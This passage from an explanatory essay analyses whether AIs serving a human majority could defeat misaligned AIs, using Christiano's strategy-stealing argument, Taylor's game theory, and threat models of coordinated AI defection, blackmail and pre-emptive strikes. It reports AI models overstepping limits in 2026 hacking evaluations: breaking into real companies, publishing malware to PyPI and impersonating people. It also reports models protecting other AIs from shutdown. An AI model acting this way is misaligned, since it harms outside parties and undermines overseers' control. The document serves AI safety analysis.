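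A bloc with 1% of the world's hardware could therefore use a model only months behind the best. It could run far fewer copies than the majority, so the majority's advantage would be more in the number of its AIs than in how smart each one is. LeCun expected the good AIs to win partly by being smarter, but on these figures they would be only slightly smarter.

### Independent and shared faults

The 99-to-1 scenario assumes that training produced aligned AIs nearly everywhere. This is plausible if faults are independent, so that a flaw in one system is not evidence of flaws in the others. If misalignment is correlated, the AIs working for the majority may have the same flaw and belong to the misaligned side.

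To see how much this matters, imagine ten models that each run a tenth of the world's AI hardware. Each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. The expected share of misaligned hardware is 10% however the faults arise, but the chance of losing the majority, meaning that six or more of the models are misaligned, varies enormously:

| How faults arise | All ten models aligned | Six or more misaligned |
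|---|---|---|
| Separately in each model | 35% | 0.015% |
| A 5% chance of one flaw in all ten, plus separate faults | 55% | 5% |
| Only through one flaw in all ten | 90% | 10% |

In the middle row, the danger to the majority comes almost entirely from the common flaw, so making the separate faults rarer would barely reduce it. Correlation also makes the best outcome more likely, because ten models that are either all aligned or all misaligned will usually all be aligned. But it removes the cases in between, where a sound majority confronts a few bad systems, and LeCun's AI police would be useful only in those cases.

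Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that once AI becomes very powerful, AI systems would probably be much alike, especially in how well aligned they are. His reasons were largely economic. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so its owner can afford to run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to license a copy than to train a rival. A government that distrusts a foreign system might insist on its own, but it would still imitate the method that had already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers would then use the first system to help build its successors, which would tend to inherit its alignment or misalignment. Less careful groups would eventually build an equivalent system, but by then the leaders would be too far ahead for this to be dangerous.

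Hubinger concluded that aligned and misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist side by side. If so, aligned and misaligned coalitions would hardly ever go to war, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether developers had aligned the first advanced system. One researcher who replied to him said that either almost everything is misaligned and people are dead, or almost everything is aligned and they are fine.

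The same researcher doubted that similar methods produce similar alignment. Companies adapt a general model to particular jobs with different data, and he expected those differences to affect the systems' goals. Hubinger answered that adapting a capable general model mostly changes which task it does and leaves the aims from its main training intact. They disagree about which stage of training fixes an AI's goals. If the main training does, everything built on one model shares that model's faults, but if later adjustment can change the goals, one base model could give rise to both aligned and misaligned systems. Another reader expected similar learning methods to produce quite different models anyway.

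Systems that share a fault might also want different things. Two copies that each care only about their own reward could fight over a computer, even though their goals are in one sense identical. In the 69-to-31 example, the systems holding the 30 points might leave the human side without joining the existing misaligned bloc, so that 69 points would face several quarrelling groups. This would be better for people than a united enemy, but they would still have lost the 30 points.

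Six years later, the industry only partly fits Hubinger's forecast. Several companies train their own leading models, so the world did not settle on copies of one system. Open-weight models are a few months behind the best, and they are not as harmless as he expected latecomers to be. But the peer-preservation experiments give some support to his view that rival developers would produce similar systems. In those experiments, both American and Chinese models sometimes protected other AIs from shutdown, so a tendency can spread across the industry even when no company copies another's weights.

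In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Paul Christiano (2023), who founded the Alignment Research Center, described how a fault of this kind might matter. He imagined a world in which AIs write most code, run factories and data centres, do most of the law enforcement and would fight any war. Few people understand the details, so developers train an AI by letting it act, measuring the outcome and rewarding it for a good measurement. An AI trained this way might learn to tamper with the measurement, perhaps by flattering the person who judges its work or by falsifying a log. In the extreme case, it would take control away from the people who could correct the score. Any company that trains on outcomes could produce such a system, whatever its model's design.

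A single AI would be foolish to rebel in this world, because the other AIs would stop it or report it. But if the AIs share the same fault, each one's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Christiano compared the situation to a human coup, which has two stable states. In one, every AI behaves because it expects the others to crush a rebel. In the other, every AI rebels because it expects the others to join in. A war or some other shock could move the world from the first state to the second by making it harder for people to notice and fix problems. Rebellion could also spread without a shock, because each AI that stopped obeying would make success look more likely to the others.

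The misaligned side might therefore end up with more than the 31 points in the example. Suppose AIs with another 20 points of the resources would never start a rebellion but would join one that looked likely to succeed. Once they see 30 points defect, they follow, and the split moves from 69–31 to 49–51. Inspectors would have found those AIs obedient the week before, and in a sense they were, because there was not yet a rebellion they would join.

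Early failures should warn people, but Hubinger thought systems with a common fault might all wait and defect together. His critic replied that people could still catch a clumsy AI, or show in a laboratory that a model was deceptive. When AIs share a fault, people mainly lose the chance that another AI will expose it. Christiano expected clear experimental evidence if the problem is real, and worried more about how developers would respond to it. If they just train an AI not to repeat each failure they catch, it may learn that misbehaviour works only when it is too big for anyone to correct. He considered such outcomes plausible, with a probability in the "tens of percent", and said no solution he knew of looked great, though several might work.

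### The test incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, several developers disclosed that models had attacked real organisations during hacking tests. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The model had to find a secret hidden on a simulated network. It was told it had no internet access, but the test machines, set up by an outside company called Irregular, were online by mistake.

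Other developers had used Irregular too. According to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, Meta's spokesperson confirmed that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had also got onto the internet and exploited a flaw in an outside service, and blamed the set-up of Irregular's test. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI models were involved as well. Google later confirmed a case of its own.

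Much of the similarity between the break-ins by competing companies' models has a simpler explanation than correlated misalignment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published before Google's confirmation, traces the later disclosures to the same problem that Anthropic had reported. One of Irregular's tests used a made-up company whose name happened to match a real website with weak security, and models from several developers mistook that site for their target. Irregular adds that this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The disclosures also came close together partly because the Hugging Face attack had prompted developers to search old records.

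The developers and Irregular both have reasons to favour the explanation they give. Developers would rather blame a contractor's error than their own training, and Irregular would rather describe one mistake than a pattern of them. The explanation is also incomplete. Irregular says it had given the models the internal addresses to use, and a few went to the real site anyway. The error explains how they could get out, but the models themselves decided to attack what they found.

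Anthropic's three cases show how differently models can behave after similar mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the unlucky name in four runs, taking login details and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of programs, and 15 real systems ran it. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped on its own once it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

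Four runs of one model behaved the same way, while three different models from one developer each behaved differently. This roughly fits the idea that copies share nearly all their faults and different models share fewer. The evidence is weak because the four runs also shared a scenario, while the three models faced different ones. Anthropic also warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases. It describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

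EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) describes British tests that did not involve Irregular's mistake, because AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. Agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real open-source software. The attempts failed, and AISI found no real-world harm and no escape from its test environment. Here too, however, the task was hacking, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour.

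The cases suggest that models from competing developers share a readiness to overstep when pursuing a task, at least in hacking tests. This is far from a shared wish to change sides, but it could still matter in a conflict, because a shared weakness would let an enemy use one method against many systems. If models from several companies will attack a real target when they believe it is part of an exercise, a misaligned AI might only have to convince them that they were in one. The models would then use some of the 99 points against their owners without being disloyal.

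### Who decides which bloc is good

A bloc could keep all its AIs loyal and still use them badly, so anyone who wants the good side to win has to say which side that is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an answer in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its chip supply, building quickly and slowing its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, until even its opponents did better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei called this an "entente" strategy and hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies stay in the stronger position.

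He developed the idea in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He argued that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models for a time, and they might make that lead last because AI can help build better AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still wanted to deny China chips, now partly because a comfortable lead would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. He was also more worried about his own side, writing that democracies must not use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens, and counting AI companies, by implication including his own, among the actors that might misuse AI to gain power.

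Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied to the 2024 proposal within days in *The Hopium Wars*. His main objection was that nobody yet knows how to control AI that surpasses people, and that developers are closer to building it than to learning how to control it. He called the competition a suicide race because both sides, not just the loser of the race, would be worse off if either built a system it could not control. He wanted the United States and China each to ban such systems at home out of self-interest and keep developing AI tools that people can control.

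In the terms of the 69-to-31 example, Amodei's strategy secures ownership of the resources, while Tegmark's objection is about the loyalty of the AIs running on them. Five American companies own 71% of AI computing power, so the coalition is strong in ownership. But the more of the world's hardware runs a few companies' models, the more of it a single fault in one model would turn against the coalition. A slower pace would help only if developers used the time to find such faults. The coalition's lead may also be too short to allow much care, because open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese, are about four months behind.

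Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), question whether the coalition would stay democratic. They argue that if superintelligent AI would give its owner overwhelming power over other countries, it would also give the people who control it overwhelming power at home. On this view, a government that races to build such a system because it would be decisive cannot assume that elections and courts will restrain the people in charge of it. Rivals who believed the system would be that powerful would also have reason to attack before the leader could use it.

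Amodei might answer that somebody will build these systems anyway, and that people are safer if democracies do it first. The comparison with an autocracy is fair, but it only shows that his coalition would be the better of the two. People outside the coalition would have no vote in it, and an opposing government would describe its own side as the well-intentioned one.

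## Why a majority of resources might secure a majority of the future

A coalition that starts with 99% of the world's resources may not keep that share. If a misaligned coalition with the other 1% tripled its resources every year while the larger one doubled its own, the smaller would overtake the larger in a little over eleven years. If both grew at the same rate, the split would stay at 99 to 1. The larger coalition can therefore be sure of keeping its share only if it can use every method of growth available to the smaller one.

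Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, started from the same 99-to-1 split and set out an argument for why people might keep their share:

1. Divide the 99% into 99 groups with 1% each. There are now 100 groups of equal size, and one of them is misaligned.
2. The misaligned group follows the best plan it can find for gaining influence. Each human group, helped by aligned AI, follows a plan that works equally well.
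3. Since all the groups have the same resources and equally good plans, none should expect to do better than the others, so each expects 1% of the influence over the future.
4. The 99 human groups together therefore expect 99%.

The 99% is an average over possible outcomes. It could mean that people are certain to get 99% of everything, or that they have a 99% chance of getting everything and a 1% chance of getting nothing.

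The second step depends on the strategy-stealing assumption. A misaligned AI may know exactly what it wants in the long run, but people don't yet, so the influence they gain has to be flexible. Christiano thinks the assumption is most plausible for plans for gathering resources. If a misaligned AI can get rich by running a trading firm, an aligned AI can run the same kind of firm and put the profits in its users' bank account.

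He also argues for treating influence as a share of a total. What anyone can eventually achieve depends mostly on facts about distant stars, which nobody can change now. Settling space a few decades sooner would add little, because astronomical events take far longer. So unless people cause their own extinction, their decisions mostly affect whose preferences will count and by how much.

Some plans work only for a side with enough supporters. For example, an AI might deal mainly with others who share its values, and people can do the same if their values are at least as common. Christiano concludes that a majority can copy a minority's strategies but not the reverse. He is less sure about plans that exploit an institution's rules. If a parliament's obscure procedures favour one set of values, people with other values cannot copy the manoeuvre and may have to set up a different parliament.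 He says he has no clean argument for the assumption and treats it as a plausible default.

### Copying a move and having an equally good one

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof in game theory. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could make a mark anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy, because an extra mark never does any harm. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof doesn't require anyone to copy an opponent or to know what the strategy would have been.

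The strategy-stealing argument does not work for every game. In chess, having to move can be a disadvantage, so an extra move might hurt. In Go, White usually receives extra points for moving second, so the two sides do not play on equal terms.

Readers of Christiano's post have often taken "stealing" literally. One commenter imagined two equally fast gunfighters, one of whom plans to copy the other. The winning strategy is to shoot first, so the copier is killed before he can use it. The commenter added that in Gomoku, where the aim is to line up five stones, a player who mirrors the opponent's moves is always one move behind. Another participant replied that the argument assumes only that an equally good strategy exists. Both gunfighters could have decided to draw immediately, giving each an even chance.

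Christiano gave a similar answer to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who questioned him in the comments under the post. He said an aligned AI would not need to watch its rival, because it could use whatever procedure the rival had used to find its plan. Dai suggested "strategy matching" as a better name for the assumption. He also doubted that the aligned AI could use the same procedure, because the misaligned AI would be searching for the best route to one particular goal and the aligned AI would have no such goal. Christiano agreed that this was the central issue. The assumption is essentially that good plans for reaching a long-term goal can be turned into good plans for gaining flexible influence.

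Dai offered a chess example to show why this might fail. Someone playing against a superhuman program can know that it is getting the better positions and still be unable to stop it without letting a program of their own choose every move. If the misaligned bloc's plans are too complicated for people to follow, people can match them only by handing the planning to their own AIs and trusting those AIs without being able to check the plans.

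The blog post *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares people's position to that of a hedge fund that accidentally gives a tenth of its money to a competitor. The fund can divide the remaining 90% among nine smaller funds and have each do what the competitor does. This fails if the competitor hides its methods or if the fund cannot carry them out. But knowing more about the methods can make up for having less skill, and vice versa. A fund that obtained its competitor's source code and data could get the same results without good engineers, while brilliant engineers might need only the instruction to make money. Christiano is counting on people to be like the fund with brilliant engineers, with AIs good enough to find the plans themselves.

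### What Taylor proved

Christiano took the idea of dividing the majority into groups from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, who had proved a version of it for a simple kind of game. Each of *n* players chooses an action from the same list, and all choose at once. Player *i* then receives a share

sᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ),

where a₁ to aₙ are the players' actions and x is some fact about the world that they may not know. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is also symmetric, meaning that if the players swap actions they swap shares too, so that a player's identity makes no difference. A coalition is a set of players with a joint policy, which can involve chance. If each player stands for an equal block of resources, and the shares stand for influence over the future, the 99-to-1 scenario becomes a game in which 99 of 100 players are on the human side.

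Taylor first showed that a majority can sometimes take nearly everything. Suppose that 100 players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number divide the prize equally. A coalition of 60 can draw a number at random, keep it secret and have all its members name it. Each outsider then has a 1-in-1,000 chance of naming the same number, and the 40 outsiders together expect less than 0.1% of the prize. Their expected share approaches zero as the range of numbers grows. She proved that for any number of players, there is a symmetric game in which any majority can take nearly everything.

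So no policy can guarantee a minority a worthwhile share in every symmetric game. This would matter to people if they ever lost their majority through a chain of defections.

Christiano's argument requires her other theorem. For any whole number k greater than 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares. It can do so whatever the unknown fact x turns out to be, provided it knows the other players' policy.

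Suppose a coalition of 80 players faces 20 opponents, so that k is 5. The opponents might agree to toss a coin and all build factories if it lands heads or all buy weapons if it lands tails. The coalition can copy this policy by dividing into four groups of 20, each of which tosses its own coin and follows the same rule. All five groups of 20 then follow the same policy. Because the game is symmetric, exchanging any two groups would change nothing, so all five must expect the same share. The shares add up to 1, so each group expects a fifth and the coalition expects four fifths.

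When the coalition doesn't divide evenly, the leftover players can do anything. They cannot receive less than nothing, so the k equal groups still have at most the whole prize to divide, and the opponents still expect at most 1/k of it. The coalition's guarantee then depends on how many full groups it can form:

| Coalition's share of the players | Groups as large as the opposition | Players left over | Guaranteed expected share |
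|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | none | 99% |
| 80% | 4 | none | 80% |
| 70% | 2 | 10% | 66.7% |
| 60% | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 51% | 1 | 2% | 50% |

In the 69-to-31 example, the aligned side could still form two groups of 31, but its guarantee would fall from 99% to two thirds.

Taylor's interest in the unknown fact x came from a problem about solar panels, which she described in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user’s behalf*. In this problem, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and people disagree about which. Some buy panels that absorb green light and others buy panels that absorb blue. An AI buying panels for an undecided user can divide the user's money the way everyone else divides theirs. If the user has a tenth of all the money and others spend 60% of theirs on green panels, the AI should spend 60% of the user's money on green panels too. The user will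 then produce a tenth of the energy whichever colour the sun turns. Putting everything on green would raise this to about 16% under a green sun and reduce it to nothing under a blue one. The AI can therefore protect its user's relative position without knowing which colour the sun will turn, as long as it can find out what others are buying.

### A majority that loses

A majority can lose a symmetric zero-sum game, in which one side's gains are the other's losses, even if it sees its opponents' moves before choosing its own. One early reaction to the theorem was therefore mistaken in holding that it shows only that a majority can expect not to lose such a game.

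Five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the more common colour pay 1 each, and those who chose the less common colour divide the money equally. Two of the players, the duumvirate, agree that one will choose red and the other blue. The remaining three, the triumvirate, have four options:

| The triumvirate chooses | Everyone's choices | Triumvirate's result | Duumvirate's result |
|---|---|---|---|
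| 3 blue | 4 blue, 1 red | −3 | +3 |
| 2 blue, 1 red | 3 blue, 2 red | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 blue, 2 red | 2 blue, 3 red | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 red | 1 blue, 4 red | −3 | +3 |

If all three members of the triumvirate choose blue, they pay 1 each. The duumvirate's blue player also pays 1, but its red player collects all 4. If the triumvirate chooses two blue and one red, the three blue players pay 1 each and the two red players receive 1.5 each. The triumvirate's total is then −1 − 1 + 1.5 = −0.5. The other two options are the same with the colours exchanged. So the triumvirate's smallest possible loss is 0.5, and choosing at random cannot reduce it.

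Adding 1 to each player's result and dividing by 5 turns these results into shares. No share can then be negative, and the five shares add up to 1. The triumvirate's best total is (−0.5 + 3)/5 = 0.5, and the duumvirate has (0.5 + 2)/5 = 0.5. So 60% of the players get 50% of the shares, which is exactly what Taylor's theorem guarantees them. This game is therefore a counterexample to any better guarantee for a 60% coalition in symmetric games.

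The same is true of larger coalitions. With ten players and three colours, a minority of three can choose a different colour each, and the other seven can then get at most two thirds, the figure in the table for 70%. More generally, if the minority has as many members as there are colours and each chooses a different one, the majority can never get more than its guarantee.

Two members of the coalition of three can match the coalition of two if one chooses red and the other blue. Each pair then gains 0.5, and the fifth player loses 1 whichever colour they choose. The majority loses because it has a member left over. It can also break up, since the two members who form a pair would do better to abandon the third than to share the loss. With seven players and two colours, a coalition of four has nobody left over, and it beats a coalition of three by taking two thirds of the shares.

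This matters little for a split as uneven as 99 to 1, because the leftover players are always fewer than the opponents and so can barely reduce a very large majority's guarantee. For example, a coalition with 98.7% of the players is guaranteed 98.68%. The colour game matters when the sides are closer in size, as they would be after a large defection.

### How far the world resembles the model

Symmetry is a strong condition because groups with equal wealth can have very different capabilities. Suppose AI hardware made up 2% of the world's wealth, and a misaligned bloc held its 1% entirely in that form. It would have half of the world's AI computing power, and the 99 human groups would share the other half. Each human group would be as wealthy as the misaligned bloc but would have, on average, far less of the computing power that mattered for the conflict. The human groups could sell land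 to buy more chips, but only as fast as factories could make them.

Such differences can also help the majority. If building a leading chip factory takes 5% of the world's resources, the misaligned bloc cannot build one, but five human groups together can. Taylor's policy of dividing into groups gives the majority a minimum outcome, and the majority can do better by pooling its resources.

The coalition in Taylor's theorem also learns its opponents' policy before choosing its own, and a misaligned AI is unlikely to reveal its plans. In principle, people don't need this knowledge if they know the rules of the game. John Nash proved that a symmetric game with finitely many players and actions always has an equilibrium in which everyone follows the same policy, possibly a random one, and nobody can gain by switching to another. If all 99 human groups follow this policy, the misaligned group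 can expect at most 1% whatever it does. This fits Christiano's reply to Dai, since each group can work out the policy without observing the others. But the world economy has no defined set of rules, and to find anything close to such a policy, people would need AIs that plan at least as well as the misaligned group's, and would have to use the plans those AIs found.

Another difficulty, Taylor pointed out, is that the best action often depends on a group's circumstances. A group next to a large river may do best by building a dam, which a group in the desert cannot copy. The desert group can copy the method that led to the dam, which might be to survey its own territory and build whatever produces the cheapest power. The "actions" in the model therefore have to be general methods for turning one's circumstances into resources. Taylor didn't see an obvious way to infer such a method from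 another agent's behavior, and left this as an open problem.

Spying affects the two theorems differently. In the number-naming game, all 60 members of the coalition have to keep the same secret. If one of them leaks the number, the 40 outsiders can name it too and take 40% of the prize. Taylor thought a small coalition could spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a secret shared by the whole majority is hard to rely on. Her policy of copying in groups does not need such a secret. When 80 players face 20, each group of 20 in the majority shares its coin toss only among its own members, and the opponents have to keep their own secret among just as many players. The proof still fails if the opponents learn the results of the tosses before they act, because they could then choose their actions in response.

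The shares in the model always add up to 1, so nobody can destroy part of the prize. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter under Christiano's post, observed that in the real world a war could leave less for everybody, and a bloc that minds this less than its opponents can use the threat of war in bargaining.

### An enemy that strikes first

Everyone in Taylor's model also acts at the same time and knows that a game is being played. The commenter who brought up gunfighters thought that a misaligned AI would try to avoid both conditions. It would hide until it could kill or disable nearly everyone in a single strike that nobody could block. People could likewise strike first and destroy the AI with overwhelming force, but only if they knew about it. He believed that current technology favours attackers so heavily that a hostile group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high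 chance of winning.

Another participant replied that Christiano had already covered such cases in his list of eleven ways the assumption could fail. The first commenter still thought these cases belonged at the start of the argument, because a bloc that can eliminate the other 99% ends up with everything.

The assumption can hold without doing people any good. Imagine that each of the 100 groups could secretly prepare a strike that would destroy all the others, and that they are equally quick. Each then has a 1% chance of striking first, so the chance that some human group wins is 99%, just as Christiano's argument implies. But the other 98 human groups die along with the misaligned one. If the human groups hold back because they don't want to kill anyone, or because they don't know that a race has begun, the misaligned group wins without competition. The human groups had an equally good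 strategy for gaining influence, but decent people would not use it.

In the original 99-to-1 scenario, people discover the AI's conduct before any open conflict, but they would still be at a disadvantage if it had spent the preceding years preparing. How much that preparation would help the AI depends on how easily a small bloc can do enormous damage, and symmetry between the groups doesn't determine that.

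### How much weight the assumption can bear

Christiano concludes in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that the assumption "isn't really true", but he considers it a good enough approximation to act on, as long as people examine each way it could fail. Under the assumption, alignment researchers only need to build an AI that gains flexible influence for people as effectively as a misaligned AI would gain it for itself, even if their AI doesn't know what people ultimately want.

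Many readers accepted his list of failures and rejected his conclusion. One wrote that he would have changed only the ending, to say that the assumption is more or less totally false. In a poll on the Alignment Forum, readers estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Only four of the 23 respondents put it above 50%, and the median was 28%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said 21%. The respondents were volunteers on a specialist forum, so the poll is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

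Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted the argument's starting point more than the argument itself. He thought people would probably keep at least 99% of the resources if they had solved alignment, already held 99% and weren't fighting among themselves. But he could not easily see how they would reach that position. In the futures that worried him most, developers fail to solve alignment but deploy their systems anyway, and the misaligned AIs end up with most of the resources. He suggested that a 99-to-1 split could arise if developers had mostly solved alignment and a few misaligned systems appeared by accident or through malice.

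Christiano adds that a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something harmful, so a large coalition of people would not have to rely on matching its opponent's strategies. Governments, for example, stop criminal gangs from extorting money instead of trying to extort it as efficiently themselves. A majority that shut down the misaligned AI's data centres early enough would keep nearly everything, even if it could not have matched the AI's plans. It would have to notice the danger in time, agree to act and win any fight that followed. Greater numbers help more in some kinds of fighting than in others.

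## Advantages the aligned side cannot copy

A majority that doesn't stop a misaligned bloc early has to compete with it. *The strategy-stealing assumption* gives eleven reasons why people might lose ground even if they start with 99% of the world's resources. In most of them, either the misaligned bloc gets more influence from each unit of resources than people do, or it can do damage out of proportion to its size.

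If a misaligned bloc holds 1% of resources and each unit is worth m units of the majority's, its effective share is m / (99 + m). That share is about 2% if the bloc is twice as productive as the majority and about 9% if it is ten times as productive. It would have to be 99 times as productive to equal the majority. Separate advantages multiply, so a twofold and a tenfold advantage together make m equal to 20 and the share about 17%. If defections have already split the resources 69 to 31, the misaligned side equals the majority once m reaches about 2.2.

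### What alignment costs

Christiano considers failure to align AI the most important item on his list. In his extreme example, every smart AI inevitably wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Building one would help somebody who wants paperclips but be useless to everyone else, so people would own 99% of the resources and have no capable AI to manage them. In milder cases, aligned AI exists but comes with an alignment tax.

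If alignment only makes AI less efficient, it does little harm to a large majority. When aligned AI gets half as much out of the same hardware, m is 2 and people still have 98%. Slower growth is worse because the effect compounds. Suppose the misaligned bloc doubles its resources every year. If alignment limits the majority to 50% growth, the bloc catches up in about 16 years. At 80% growth, it takes about 44 years.

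Oversight also takes time. If a plan has 100 steps that each take an AI one minute, an AI without oversight finishes in under two hours, while one that waits an hour for a person to approve each step needs more than four days. If people approve only the five riskiest steps, it finishes in under seven hours, but someone has to identify those steps in advance. Delays like these cost money in business and could decide the outcome of an attack.

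The disadvantages that developers have measured so far are much smaller. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its filters for blocking dangerous requests added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In January 2026 it described a version that needed much less extra computing. *Safety Tax* (Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training made reasoning models safer but worse at reasoning.

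Even an overhead of 23.7% would raise a misaligned bloc's effective share only from 1% to about 1.2%. But these overheads come from stopping a model from helping with harmful requests. Nobody can yet measure the overhead of giving a very capable AI the right goals, because nobody knows how to do it reliably.

The tax may do more harm by tempting people to avoid it. A company in the majority can save money by running a system it understands less well. In the comments under his post, Christiano said he was particularly concerned about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He said this probably belonged on his list.

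Christiano also applies the idea to institutions, which can pursue ends that none of their members would choose. If large organisations work much better when they aim for measurable results, a society might end up pursuing those results and sacrificing what its members care about. He worries about this less than about AI because he thinks institutions are still considerably weaker than people, and he is fairly optimistic that similar principles will help with both problems.

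### People as a weak point

Aligned AIs have to keep people alive, and their enemies can take advantage of that. A misaligned AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people need for food. Christiano points out that the misaligned side might be the vulnerable one, since machines rely on complicated infrastructure that an enemy can also attack. But the aligned side's AIs rely on the same kind of infrastructure, so the aligned side would have both weaknesses.

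Aligned AIs not only have a duty to protect people but also depend on them for instructions. "Do what this person wants" is a simple instruction only while the person is there to ask. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can store complete copies of that goal in many places, whereas an AI that serves a particular woman loses its source of instructions if she dies. As a last resort, Christiano suggests putting people into some form of storage and reviving them after the conflict. He thinks this would work and almost certainly won't be necessary, but that most people would hate a world in which it was.

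An enemy also doesn't need to kill people if it can change what they want. If it persuades someone to share its goals, that person's AI will faithfully help the enemy. LeCun proposed a personal assistant that filters out hostile persuasion, but that assumes the assistant can recognise manipulation and that its user lets it block friends and news as well as strangers. Christiano considers a stricter defence, in which people talk to others only under tightly controlled conditions. He suspects that persuasion could be a worse problem than physical attack because people would be much less willing to give up contact with each other than to hide from a plague.

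Christiano gives more weight to a related problem, that some values may be easier to spread than others. It might be easier to convince people to "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to convince them of something subtler. A movement with a more persuasive message can grow by recruiting, and its opponents can't copy the message without giving up what they believe. This could happen before anyone builds powerful AI. Christiano has mixed feelings about how bad it would be, because arguments also change people's minds in ways he approves of. But if somebody found such a message through a brute-force search for whatever persuades people, he would not take its success as a good sign.

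Values also change when no enemy is trying to change them. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to make later generations share them. Christiano calls this the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed historically, but he worries about it perhaps a tenth as much as about other kinds of drift. People today have their own values because earlier generations gave way to them, and he feels some obligation to do the same. He also thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within 60 years, which would make handing over to a new generation optional. He worries more about changes such as genetic engineering, which might alter what people want in much stranger ways.

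### Threats and reckless gambles

Suppose the misaligned AI threatens to destroy everything unless it receives half. If the whole world is worth 100, the possible results are:

| | People's share | The AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| People give in | 50 | 50 |
| People refuse and the AI backs down | 99 | 1 |
| People refuse and the AI carries out the threat | 0 | 0 |

If people think the AI will carry out its threat with probability p, refusing is worth 99 × (1 − p) to them, which is more than 50 if p is below about 49%. An AI that values its own 1% has a reason to back down at the last moment, so people might reasonably refuse.

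The AI can remove this option by building a device that goes off automatically if people don't give in. This is also a gamble for the AI, which gets 50 if people give in, nothing if they don't, and 1 if it never makes the threat. The gamble is worth taking if the chance that people give in is above 2%. People who hope to deter the AI by standing firm must therefore convince it that they would refuse at least 98% of the time.

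The majority cannot use the same threat, because the minority's advantage comes from having so little to lose. If the majority threatened to destroy everything unless the AI handed over its 1%, it would risk its own 99% to gain 1%, which makes sense only if the AI is more than 99% likely to give in.

Refusal is most credible when people would prefer it even after the AI has built its device. If they have spread out and defended themselves well enough that an attack would destroy only 40% of what they have, refusing leaves them with about 59 even if the attack is certain. That is better than the 50 they would keep by giving up half, so they don't need to make any promise. They also have a reason to refuse if several other groups could make the same threat, because giving up half again would leave them with 25.

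If the attack really would destroy everything, people have to commit in advance to refusing, for example by giving the decision to a system that cannot give in, and the AI has to know this before it builds the device. Both sides then want to commit first, and if each does so without knowing about the other, carrying out both commitments destroys everything. A blackmailer that doesn't mind dying and losing its 1% is also harder to deter. Christiano had no strong view of how serious such threats would be, but he could imagine them being "a big deal".

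The same imbalance encourages reckless gambles. A technology might double the misaligned bloc's share from 1% to 2% but have a 5% chance of destroying the world. The bloc's expected share would rise to 0.95 × 2% = 1.9%, so the gamble is worth taking even if the bloc wants to survive. The majority could gain at most one percentage point from a similar risk, and its expected share would fall from 99% to 95%. If the misaligned AI doesn't care whether the world survives, it will accept much worse odds.

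Christiano does not think recklessness matters much overall, because causing extinction on purpose seems far easier than causing it by accident. Fewer people would try to cause it, but he doesn't think they are rare enough to make accidents the larger danger. He says this depends on the technology and that he could easily be wrong. Wei Dai pointed out that someone who wanted to end all suffering might deliberately build an AI to kill everyone, and Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. No division of resources would satisfy them, so the majority would have to stop them.

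### Unity and saving

Misaligned AIs may cooperate more easily than people do, especially if their goals are simple enough for the exact compromise that Ruthenis described. People who don't yet know what they want have to share the proceeds of a joint project through some form of government, and they may quarrel over it. The AIs with 1% of the resources could then work as one efficient coalition while the human groups fail to form 99 others that are as efficient.

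Christiano doubts that this will be a big problem, because the harm can't exceed what the AIs gain by cooperating, and he thinks people who just want flexible influence already have decent ways to cooperate. Dai was less sure that human governance would be good enough. Unity alone is unlikely to make a misaligned side with 1% of the resources 99 times as productive, but a side with 31% would need to become only a little more than twice as productive to match the aligned side.

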